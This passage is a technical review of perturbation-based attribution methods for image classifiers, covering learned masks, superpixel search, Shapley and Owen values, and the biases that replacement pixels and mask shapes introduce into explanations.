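A mask with a free value for every pixel has tens of thousands of values to adjust, and the gradient shows how to change each of them to lower the output. The easiest solution is often a pattern that makes the network misclassify the image without hiding the object. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to small, carefully computed changes of this kind.

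Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that added swirls along the rim of a cup and another that left a pole in place and put sharp marks in the sky. The second mask used the same penalty weights as the finished method but replaced the masked region with a constant colour, which creates sharp contrasts more easily than a blur does. The penalties therefore don't guarantee a sensible mask for every kind of replacement.

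The finished method has four safeguards: the blur, the random shifts, the smoothness penalty and a coarse mask of only 28 by 28 cells, which the method enlarges eight times and blurs slightly. All four work by excluding complicated shapes, including any that the classifier uses.

### The shape inside the penalties

If every mask cell is either fully kept or fully removed, the smoothness term is roughly proportional to the length of the mask's border. With λ₂ = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.40 for a block of 10 by 10 cells and about 0.58 for a strip of 4 by 25 cells, which has the same area. To be chosen, the strip has to lower the probability by 0.18 more than the block does. The penalty is smallest for a compact blob with rounded corners, so a thin feature such as a pole is at a disadvantage regardless of the classifier.

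Soft edges are cheaper than sharp ones. If the mask fades evenly from 0 to 1 over k cells, each cell of border costs λ₂ × k^(1−β). A wider fade also removes more of the image, which costs about λ₁ × k/2. For a long straight border, and a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the fade, one can work out which width is cheapest. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials* give two pairs of settings, the second chosen to produce sharper masks:

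| | Default | Sharper |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| β | 3 | 2 |
| Area cost of removing 100 cells | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Cheapest width of the fade | 7.4 cells (59 pixels) | 4.5 cells (36 pixels) |

The default settings favour an edge that fades over about a quarter of the image's width, and the other pair favours one that fades over a sixth. Neither width depends on the photograph or the network. As with RISE's smooth maps, a broad, soft blob doesn't show that the evidence is spread out.

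Boxes drawn from the default masks failed to match the object in 46.0% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 43.2% for boxes from the sharper masks. But the sharper masks also suppressed the network's top five classes instead of only the top one, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

The coarse mask also limits detail. If one cell is switched off, enlarging it to 8 by 8 pixels and blurring it produces a spot that reaches only about a third of full strength at its centre. Completely removing a feature of that size therefore requires removing some of its surroundings.

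### What the masks of 2017 showed

Fong and Vedaldi report that their masks led to the smallest boxes that could suppress a class by 80% to 99% when blurred. The method optimises this quantity, so a good result was likely. A stronger test used 5,000 photographs and simplified each mask to a hard-edged shape. The simplified masks lowered the class score quickly whether the masked region was replaced with a blur, a constant colour or noise, so the masks probably did not depend on a quirk of the blur.

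Some masks were also checked by hand. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Many training photographs for that class seem to contain spoons.

In 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes, the masks on average removed more around the eyes than around the feet in every class. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that eyes are more important to the network. That is plausible, but the search starts from a circle in the middle of the image and favours a single compact blob, so feet near the edge would tend to score lower regardless of their importance.

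The method was weaker on everyday scenes with several objects. In the pointing game on about 20,000 photographs from the COCO collection, it had a hit rate of 37.5%, compared with 44.5% for the sliding grey square and 45.4% for a sliding soft-edged circle that blurs what it covers. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected a high score, because a minimal mask may cover only part of an object. They also found that the method failed on very small objects, which they attributed to the area and smoothness penalties.

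### Extremal perturbations: fixing the area

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set exchange rates between probability, area and smoothness, and there is no natural value for either. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this trade-off by fixing the area in advance. For a share a of the image, they look for the mask that maximises the class score when the network sees only that share clearly:

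m_a = the mask with area a, from a family of smooth masks, that gives the highest f

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a target list. For a = 20%, the first 80% of the list are zeros and the rest are ones. A penalty on the difference pushes the mask towards the target area and towards values of 0 or 1. The penalty's weight is so large that its exact value has little effect on the result.

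The mask is smooth because of how the method builds it. The method starts with a coarse grid of values and places a disc with a flat centre and soft edges at every grid point, scaled by the value there. Each pixel takes the highest value of any disc that covers it. An ordinary blur would weaken an isolated point, but taking the highest value keeps its centre at full strength. The mask is in effect a union of discs, so it can't show anything narrower than one disc. The preference for rounded shapes is now built into the mask, so there is no weight to adjust.

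Fong and colleagues searched for masks covering 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. At 5%, the best mask typically showed a distinctive part, such as a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk. By 20%, it showed more of the object. In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph did. Blurring a selected area of about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring the whole photograph.

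The smallest area at which a smooth mask can match the score of the intact photograph is called a*. The search tries only six areas and may miss the best mask for each, so the value it finds is an upper estimate.

The masks for different areas come from separate searches, so a larger mask doesn't necessarily contain a smaller one. Fong and colleagues tested whether the score at least rises with area for areas below a*, and it did for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs. They take this as a sign that networks mostly add up evidence steadily. However, the test is easy to pass, because if a* is 5% or 10%, at most one of the six areas lies below it and there is nothing to compare.

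This method scored much higher in the pointing game than the 2017 version. On VOC07 with the network VGG16, its hit rate was 88.0%, compared with 86.9% for RISE and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scored higher than this method on VOC07 with ResNet50 (90.4% to 88.9%) and on COCO with both networks. These figures measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. Fong and colleagues had to add up masks of four sizes and blur the sum to obtain their method's hit rates.

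*Extremal Contours* (2025) makes the shape assumption explicit. It describes the mask by a centre and the distance from it to the edge in each direction, and penalises large areas and irregular outlines. This mask can't cover two separate headlamps without also covering some of the car between them.

Simple shapes also don't solve the problem of what the removed area looks like. When its appearance pushes the classifier's output towards certain classes (missingness bias), learned masks can do no better than random ones.

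### Searching subsets of superpixels

A search can also keep the regions fixed and look for the best combination of them. Fong and Vedaldi cite an early example that greyed out segments one by one until the network misclassified the image. Recent methods usually build up the image instead. The standard one, Greedy, tries each superpixel alone and keeps the one that gives the highest output. It then tries each remaining superpixel together with those already kept, adds the best one, and repeats this until all are ranked.

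Greedy can miss features that only work together, because it adds one region at a time. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore give it a better starting set. They divide each image into 64 superpixels with SLICO, a version of SLIC that sets the compactness itself, and test two ways of finding the set:

- CoPAIR merges neighbouring superpixels into about 16 larger groups, scores each group alone and then scores pairs of the best ones.
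- TRACE looks for the best set of exactly eight superpixels, of which there are 4.4 billion. It draws 32 sets at random, keeps the best seven, and makes the superpixels that appear often in them more likely in the next round. After five rounds it returns the best set it has tried.

Greedy then orders the superpixels in the starting set, keeps as many as it needs to reach 80% of the set's score, and puts the rest back among the candidates. These are the results for ResNet-101 on photographs that it classified correctly. The last column corresponds to SRG if both tests use the same replacement:

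| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.374 |
| HSIC | 0.625 | 0.227 | 0.398 |
| IGOS++, a learned mask | 0.484 | 0.356 | 0.128 |
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.711 |
| CoPAIR, then Greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 0.694 |
| TRACE, then Greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.706 |

The large gap between Greedy and the first three methods arises partly because Greedy chooses each region by the same output that the insertion test later records, while RISE and HSIC estimate a region's influence over many randomly masked images. A search that tries thousands of combinations may also find some that raise the output for no good reason, as the free masks of 2017 did, and these would still score well on the insertion test.

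The benefit of a better start is less clear than the paper's title suggests. On ResNet-101, TRACE improved insertion by 0.007 but made deletion worse by 0.012. It did better on CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with captions, where insertion rose from 0.839 to 0.872 and the difference from 0.731 to 0.752 on 100 photographs. Starting from eight random superpixels was worse than starting from nothing, so the gain depends on which superpixels are in the set. Sets taken from a soft mask optimised over the same 64 superpixels also did worse than plain Greedy.

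The chosen superpixels change with the size of the set. The top four in TRACE's sets of eight included, on average, only 43% of those it chose when limited to four, yet the insertion scores were almost equal, at 0.872 and 0.868. Several different sets may support the prediction about equally well, as either headlamp of a car might, or the random search may stop at different solutions. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat one set as the only evidence for the prediction.

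Gu and colleagues also tested the sets without Greedy, on models that answer questions about images. For one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a single set of ten superpixels corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers. Greedy corrected 268, but it could try a sequence of sets and used about 25 times as many runs.

### Cost and access to gradients

A gradient step takes one run of the model and a backward pass through it, so it costs more than a single model run.

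| Method | Cost per photograph | Needs gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | 300 gradient steps | Yes |
| Extremal Perturbations | 1,600 gradient steps per area, 9,600 for six areas | Yes |
| Greedy, 64 superpixels | about 4,100 runs | No |
| PhaseWin, a faster form of Greedy | about 1,500 to 2,200 runs | No |
| TRACE, then Greedy | about 3,600 to 4,100 runs | No |
| TRACE, the set alone | about 164 runs | No |

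Ordering 64 superpixels one at a time takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials. Greedy's count is about twice that, which would fit a search that runs the model on both the chosen superpixels and the remainder. The number of runs Greedy needs grows with the square of the number of regions, so 128 superpixels would take about four times as many. For TRACE's set alone, the number of runs depends mainly on the number of rounds and samples.

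Fong and Vedaldi point out that their method's 300 steps compare well with 5,000 samples for LIME. But the search needs gradients, so it can't explain a model whose owner provides only the outputs, even though they describe it as suitable for any black box. Gradients also take memory. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, IGOS++ needed 35.2 gigabytes, or 18.4 with memory-saving settings, while TRACE needed 7.2.

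## Shapley values on rectangles and on image-aligned regions

A search for the best set of regions can leave out a cue that works just as well as one it selects. The Shapley value gives credit to both cues, but calculating it exactly usually takes far too many runs of the classifier. Methods for images reduce the number of runs by grouping pixels, and the choice of groups affects both the scores and the amount of computation.

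### The cost of an exact calculation

If each of n regions is either visible or replaced, there are 2ⁿ possible images. The formula for one region's Shapley value compares pairs of these images and uses all of them. The same classifier runs serve every region, so computing all the Shapley values also takes 2ⁿ runs, and each extra region doubles that number. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) considers an image of 10 by 10 pixels. Even if each run took a billionth of a second, scoring every pixel exactly would take tens of trillions of years. The developers of SHAP, a widely used software library for Shapley explanations, consider exact calculation practical for fewer than about 15 features.

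Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, included a sampling method called Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the outputs, but it weights the images differently. An image that shows s of the n regions has the weight

w(s) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The linear model must also give the correct output for the intact image and for the fully replaced one. If the fit includes every combination, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice Kernel SHAP draws a sample, with heavily weighted images more likely to appear, and the coefficients are estimates.

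These weights are largest for images in which almost everything is visible or almost everything is hidden. With 49 regions, the images with one region visible or one hidden carry 23% of the total weight, and those with 17 to 32 visible regions carry 15%. LIME hides each region with probability one half, so about 98% of its images have 17 to 32 visible regions.

Kernel SHAP works with any regions, so the user has to choose them, and they stay fixed throughout the calculation even if the choice is poor.

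### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen published a variant of the Shapley value in 1977 for games in which the players belong to groups. The Owen value first divides the credit between the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. For a region i in a group of g regions, with m groups in total, it is

Ω(i) = Σ [v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S)] / [m × C(m−1, |H|) × g × C(g−1, |S|)]

Here v is the output with only the listed regions visible. H runs over all selections of the other groups, each taken whole, and |H| is the number of groups in H. S runs over all subsets of i's group that exclude i.

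As an example, take four regions of a car photograph: the left headlamp A, the right headlamp B, the maker's badge C and a piece of empty road D. The output for "car" is 0.9 if at least one of A, B and C is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, so m and g are both 2 and every term has a weight of ¼:

Ω(A) = ¼ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ¼ [v(AB) − v(B)] + ¼ [v(ACD) − v(CD)] + ¼ [v(ABCD) − v(BCD)]

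The first difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other three are 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so A scores 0.2. The same calculation for all four regions gives:

| Region | Effect if all others are hidden | If only its partner is visible | If only the other group is visible | If all others are visible | Owen value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left lamp | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| B, right lamp | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
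| C, badge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| D, road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods divide the full 0.8. The classifier treats the badge and the two lamps alike, but the Owen value gives the badge twice as much as either lamp. If we grouped the left lamp with the badge and the right lamp with the road, the right lamp would score 0.4 and the badge 0.2. SHAP's developers see this as an advantage, because a group of related features gets the credit it would have had as a single feature. That makes sense if the two lamps really are one cue, but if the groups are arbitrary, the difference between the scores is arbitrary too. For an additive classifier, the Owen and Shapley values are the same whatever the grouping.

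Computing the Owen value here requires 12 of the 16 possible images. The other four, which show one region from each group, are not needed because one group is always whole or absent while the other is divided.

The saving grows quickly if the groups are themselves divided into groups. In a balanced binary tree, where every group splits into two equal halves until single regions remain, n regions take ⅔ × (n² − 1) runs plus the two reference runs. The table compares this with the exact Shapley value and with h-Shap, the method that Teneggi and colleagues proposed:

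| Regions | Exact Shapley value | Owen value, binary tree | h-Shap, at most, for each relevant region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 172 | 32 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,732 | 48 |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 43,692 | 64 |

Even the Owen value would take about 1.7 billion runs of the classifier to compute for every pixel of a 224 by 224 image. Practical methods therefore divide only the parts of the image that seem to matter.

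### Halving the image into rectangles

SHAP's tool for images, the Partition Explainer, uses a tree of rectangles. It halves the image along its longer side, then halves each half along its longer side, and so on. The program code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact image and on the fully replaced one. The difference is the credit to be divided.
2. Halve the image and run the model twice, with only one half visible each time. Each half now has two measured effects, one with the other half hidden and one with it visible, and each effect has a weight of ½.
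3. Put the four effects in a queue. Take out the one with the largest size multiplied by its weight.
4. Halve its rectangle and run the model twice more, adding one piece at a time to whatever was visible when the effect was measured. This replaces the effect with four new ones of half the weight, two for each piece.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out. Any credit that still belongs to a whole rectangle is spread over its pixels.

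By default, the algorithm is limited to 500 runs, enough for 249 splits after the two reference runs. Dividing the image evenly into 16 squares of 56 by 56 pixels would take 172 runs, and the next level, with 32 rectangles, would take 684. Within the limit, the algorithm can therefore reach finer detail only in parts of the image, leaving the rest coarse.

An algorithm that chooses splits by the size of the effect can miss evidence that cancels out. If a rectangle holds equal evidence for and against the class, covering it changes nothing, so the algorithm splits it last. A dog and a cat in the same rectangle could then both disappear from the map.

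h-Shap divides each rectangle into quadrants, which are the same pieces that two rounds of halving would produce. It runs all 16 combinations of the four quadrants and calculates their exact Shapley values. It then drops every quadrant whose value is not above a threshold and divides the others in the same way, with everything outside them replaced, until the pieces reach a minimum size. All the pieces that remain get the same score.

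Equal scores suit the classifiers Teneggi and colleagues considered, which respond if at least one part of the image contains the target, such as an infected cell in a blood smear. They tested h-Shap on artificial images containing crosses, 112 blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels and 300 street scenes with green traffic lights. It matched the marked objects better than the other Shapley methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. Agreement with human markings is better evidence here than usual because the object's presence defines the label, but a classifier could still have learned a cue beside the object.

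The method fails when the pieces are too small for the classifier to recognise the target, which happened on the blood smears with pieces of 5 by 5 pixels. Teneggi and colleagues point out that an important feature may lie between quadrants, and they suggest shifting the grid and averaging the maps, much as RISE does.

### What a badly placed cut costs

How much the position of a cut matters is easiest to see in an additive classifier. Suppose that an image consists of 8 by 8 cells and that an object of 2 by 2 cells carries all the evidence, evenly spread. The algorithm of the Partition Explainer needs the following numbers of runs, besides the two reference runs, to confine all the credit to the object:

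| Where the cuts fall | Runs |
|---|---|
| The first split separates the object from the background | 2 |
| Rectangles, object in a corner of the image | 30 |
| Rectangles, object in the centre | 490 |

When the object is in the corner, four halvings isolate it. The number of measured effects for the rectangle that contains it doubles at each level, so the algorithm needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 runs. When the object is in the centre, the first two rounds of cuts split it into quarters, each in a different rectangle. The algorithm then has to follow all four rectangles down to single cells, which takes 2 + 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 490 runs.

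With a limit of 100 runs, most of the credit for the central object would remain in four blocks that together cover four times its area, so the map would look blurred even though the classifier's evidence has sharp borders.

Dividing the credit among parts of an object does not by itself cause an error. Each quarter of the object gets a quarter of the credit, and the Shapley values add up to the right total. This holds even for a classifier that responds only to the complete object, whereas LIME's scores for a shape spread over four superpixels add up to only half of its effect. The error occurs when the cutting stops before it reaches the object's borders.

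### ShapBPT: merging by colour

Two papers from February 2026 replace the rectangles with regions that follow the content of the image. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers first developed for representing an image at several scales. They build it from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance:

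distance = (r² + g² + b²) × area × √perimeter

All the quantities describe the region that the merger would create, and r, g and b are the ranges (highest minus lowest) of its red, green and blue values. If two possible mergers have the same area and perimeter, but one spans 10 levels of each colour and the other spans 100, the second distance is 100 times as large. The area term makes small regions merge early, which keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged outlines.

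Building the tree for a 224 by 224 image takes 50,175 mergers and no runs of the classifier. ShapBPT then starts from the top of the tree, so its first split undoes the last merger. If the object was one of the last two regions, two runs are enough to separate it from the background.

From there the procedure follows the Partition Explainer, with two runs for each split. Rashid and colleagues give two different rules for choosing the next split. The rule in their main text is to split the region with the largest total score, but the rule in their pseudo-code is to split the one with the highest weight, which would divide the tree level by level regardless of the outputs. SHAP's own code multiplies the weight by the size of the effect.

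ShapBPT can keep dividing a region that turns out to matter, which LIME can't do with its fixed superpixels. But the borders still depend on colour. If a grey cat lies on a grey sofa, parts of the cat may merge with parts of the sofa early on, and the algorithm would have to go far down the tree to separate them. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on 100 photographs, with 100 runs each, leaving out the colour term lowered the best overlap with the object's outline by 24%, and leaving out the perimeter term lowered it by 4%.

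The main experiments compared ShapBPT with the rectangle tree at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, using insertion and deletion to measure faithfulness. Two other scores measured how much the highest-scoring pixels overlapped an outline of the object, one at the best threshold and one over all thresholds.

| Task | Model | Images | ShapBPT compared with rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet50 | 574 | Better on deletion, slightly worse on insertion, strongest on overlap |
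| The same photographs | Artificial linear model | 574 | Better on all scores at every budget |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | SwinViT, a transformer | 621 | Better on all scores |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ViT-Base16, a transformer | 593 | Better overall |
| Detecting objects in MS-COCO | Yolo11s | 274 | Better on most scores |
| Recognising hair colour and glasses in CelebA | Convolutional network | 400 | Strong mainly on overlap |
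| Finding defects in hazelnuts in MVTec | VAE-GAN, which reconstructs images | 280 | Better, especially on overlap |

The gains appear in both faithfulness and overlap, but are more consistent in overlap. Their size is harder to judge because the paper plots the scores without listing them. The statistical tests compare all the methods at once (up to 14) and show only that their averages are not all equal. None of them directly compares ShapBPT with rectangles.

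The artificial model outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so its evidence fills the human outline evenly and stops exactly at the border. Faithfulness and overlap are then the same thing, which gives a tree that follows visible borders an obvious advantage, although Rashid and colleagues call the experiment fully unbiased. The experiment can't show that real networks use whole objects, but it does confirm the calculation about cuts. With budgets from 100 to 2,000 runs, the rectangle tree needed many more runs to reach the same quality.

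In a user study, 20 graduate students with some background in machine learning each ranked four maps for four photographs, from most to least helpful, without knowing which method had produced each map. ShapBPT, LIME and the rectangle tree each had 1,000 runs.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangle tree | 6% | 3.24 |

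The students clearly preferred ShapBPT to rectangles (p = 0.00008). They also ranked it above Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092), but those differences were not significant at the 5% level. All 80 rankings concern the same four photographs, so even the preference over rectangles may not extend to other images. The students said they liked how crisp and noise-free the maps looked, which has no bearing on faithfulness.

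### O-Shap: merging by the classifier's output

In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) also use the Owen value, but build the groups from the classifier's responses. They argue that ordinary Shapley values fail on images because a pixel whose neighbours carry the same information would score about zero, even if the pixels matter as a group.

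This argument is mistaken. Even if its neighbours can replace it, a pixel affects the output when they are hidden, and the Shapley value takes those images into account. In the first headlamp classifier, either headlamp can replace the other, yet each scores 0.4. If no pixel in a group had an effect in any combination, adding the pixels one by one would never change the output, so the group would have no effect either. The argument does apply to methods that remove one pixel at a time.

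Zhou and colleagues require the hierarchy to have the positive T-property, which means that if the model recognises a class in one region, it must also recognise that class in every larger region that contains it. For example, if the model classifies a dog's face as "dog", it must also classify the face and its surroundings together as "dog". Rectangles can violate this property, because a larger rectangle may add clutter that changes the classification.

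To build such a hierarchy, O-Shap first divides the image along sharp edges. It then runs the model on each region alone, with the rest of the image replaced by an average value, and merges neighbouring regions G₁ and G₂ when the difference between their outputs, |f(G₁) − f(G₂)|, is small. Merging continues until the whole image is one region, usually after four or five levels.

The proof that this procedure satisfies the condition assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs, but a neural network's output for two regions together can be higher or lower than its output for either one. The last mergers also have to join regions with very different outputs, since everything ends up in one region. Small fragments shown alone will often give outputs near zero, so a piece of a dog's ear and a piece of lawn can have similar outputs, and O-Shap may merge them.

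In the paper's example of 50 features, an exact Shapley calculation takes 2⁵⁰ runs, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Zhou and colleagues arrange the features in two groups, each with five subgroups of five features, and give the number of evaluations as 2^(2+5+5) = 4,096. This figure describes how the number of evaluations grows and isn't an exact count. Computing one feature's Owen value takes 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 comparisons, or 1,024 images. Scoring all 50 features takes 9,724 different images, because each subgroup needs its own set, but this is still far fewer than 2⁵⁰.

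Zhou and colleagues describe the number of model runs as growing between the square and the cube of the number of features. For 50,176 pixels, even the square would mean 2.5 billion runs. O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per photograph with ResNet50, so it can't have calculated exact values down to single pixels. It was faster than their SHAP baseline, which took 3.65 seconds, but slower than h-Shap, which took 0.48. When the image grew from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels, O-Shap's time rose tenfold and SHAP's rose 2.6-fold, although Zhou and colleagues claim that O-Shap scales better.

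On ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with object outlines, three measures of agreement with those outlines or with boxes around the objects gave these results for ResNet50 (higher is better):

| Measure | SHAP | Sliding square | RISE | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's score on the object | 0.566 | 0.470 | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Overlap with the outline | 0.278 | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
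| Agreement with the box | 0.615 | 0.402 | 0.373 | 0.494 | 0.471 |

O-Shap clearly leads only in overlap with the outline. It is level with SHAP on the first measure and behind both SHAP and h-Shap on the third. None of these measures tests faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues list a perturbation test among their metrics but report no values for it, and they did no user study.

The table also leaves out the Owen value on rectangles and on SLIC regions, the two baselines that would show whether O-Shap's hierarchy causes the gain. Zhou and colleagues compare these baselines only in heatmaps of six photographs.

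## What the outline of a removed region tells the classifier

The Owen value, like every other score described so far, depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and any replacement adds something new to the image. A grey square on a lawn has a colour and an outline of four straight edges, which the classifier processes along with the remaining grass. The change in its output therefore combines the effects of removing the original pixels and adding the square.

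The appearance of the removed areas may push the classifier's output towards certain classes, regardless of what is left of the photograph. Researchers call this missingness bias. The outline of a removed area may also reveal the class, as a hole shaped like a pair of scissors would, which is called mask leakage. Both effects depend on the shape of the removed regions.

### From flatworm to crossword puzzle

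In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. With random squares missing, the network classified the photograph as "crossword puzzle", and a photograph full of scattered black squares looks rather like a crossword. The network was also wrong when the most or least relevant squares were missing, and its answers included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

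The main experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The photographs cover the 1,000 classes about equally, so an unbiased network's predictions should stay spread across them. When half of the squares were black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image missing, its predictions already bore little relation to the original ones. Predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were removed first, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence.

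Other flat colours and random noise gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that they had blurred completely, so blurring leaves some of the evidence in place. Very large squares also reduced the bias. With superpixels, blacking out 50 SLIC regions still strongly affected the ResNet in images that had more than 130.

### How the bias gets into an explanation

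Suppose each removed region lowers the score for "flatworm" by 0.05 through its appearance alone. LIME then adds 0.05 to the coefficient of every region. If the regions are identical squares, their ranking stays the same. If some have longer outlines or contrast more with the replacement, their coefficients rise more, and the ranking changes.

The crossword effect is worse because it comes from many squares together. Once the classifier outputs "crossword puzzle", hiding or restoring one more square hardly affects the score for "flatworm", so the coefficients depend largely on chance.

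Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show that this happens with superpixels too. They collected 100,000 of the altered images that LIME produces when it turns superpixels grey. A ResNet-50 put about 20.5% of them into three of the 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). The images came from 200 photographs that were the extreme cases from another experiment, according to the supplement, *Explaining an image classifier’s decisions using generative models*. The share could therefore differ for ordinary photographs.

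Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours on each photograph and compared the top-ranked squares. For the ResNet, explanations made with different colours agreed with each other barely more than random ones did. The researchers then blacked out the top-ranked squares and checked whether the prediction changed. LIME's ranking for the ResNet did no better on this test than a ranking for a different network or a random ranking. The learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi, applied to a 14 by 14 grid, also did no better than random.

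LIME's maps may still have been useful, because the check also blacks out squares and so has the same bias. If any 20 black squares can change the prediction, the check can't separate good maps from bad ones. Retraining supports this reading. After Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with half of the squares missing, LIME's explanations of it did better than the others. But an explanation of the retrained network may not hold for the original.

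### Vision transformers can leave squares out

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. The later layers process the tokens as a set of any size, so one can remove a square by deleting its token before these layers, without using a replacement colour.

Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for missing regions in ViT-S, a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50. For the flatworm with missing squares, it output "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. With half of the squares missing, its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes. LIME explanations of its predictions also clearly beat random ones in the check that had failed on the ResNet. Part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself, which performed much better than the ResNet even with black squares. Dropping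 tokens improved the results further.

This gives a square grid a technical advantage. If each region consists of whole tokens, the investigator can remove exactly that region. Superpixels cut across tokens, and a token can't be partly dropped. Jain and colleagues drop every token that a removed region touches, which they say removes a slightly larger area.

Removing every token that a superpixel touches can delete much more of the image than the superpixel covers. If 130 superpixels cover the image, each is about the size of a 20 by 20 square. A square of that size in a random position touches 4.8 tokens on average, so removing those tokens deletes 1,225 pixels instead of 400. Removing 50 of the 130 superpixels at random deletes roughly three quarters of all tokens, even though many of the superpixels share tokens and together they cover only 38% of the image. Jain and colleagues noticed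 that removing random superpixels disturbed the ViT more than removing random squares, and attributed this to the superpixels' larger size. The extra tokens removed are probably another reason.

Shared tokens also distort the scores. A token on the border between two superpixels is kept only if both are visible. A cue inside that token therefore affects LIME's scores in the same way as a shape split between superpixels, even if the network only adds up the evidence from its tokens. Dropping only the tokens that lie completely inside a region would be no better, because about nine in ten 20 by 20 squares contain no whole token, so removing them would change nothing.

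The grid's only advantage is that it makes the experiment cleaner. The evidence in a photograph doesn't necessarily come in squares. Dropping tokens removes the colour and edges of a hole, but the remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network can in principle still detect the hole's outline in steps of 16 pixels.

### When the mask alone gives away the class

Retraining gets a network used to grey or black areas, but it also lets the network learn from where those areas are. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this problem in ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a version of the deletion test. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the attribution map is good, removing the most important pixels first (MIF) should lower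 the accuracy.

Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good attribution map highlights the object, so ROAR replaces pixels with grey on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A classifier retrained on these images can use the position of the grey area to tell the classes apart. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

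Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with this formula:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the altered image. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and the vertical bar means "if the following is already known". The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits the accuracy that a classifier can reach. On the right, the terms are:

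- feature information, which is what the remaining pixels reveal to someone who already knows the mask
- mask information, which is what the mask reveals by itself
- the mitigator, which is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image

If the two classes in the example are equally common, knowing the class is worth 1 bit. Suppose that the map removes the whole object and that the background says nothing about the class:

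| | Flat grey replacement | Replacement that nobody can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Information in the altered image | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 50% |

The mask holds the same information whether the replacement is grey or undetectable, but only the grey replacement makes the mask visible in the image.

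Rong and colleagues tested how much information about the class masks contain by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. The masks came from eight attribution methods applied to CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The best accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for the full images. These masks consisted of individual pixels, which can trace an object in fine detail. A mask of a few large squares would probably contain much less information about the class.

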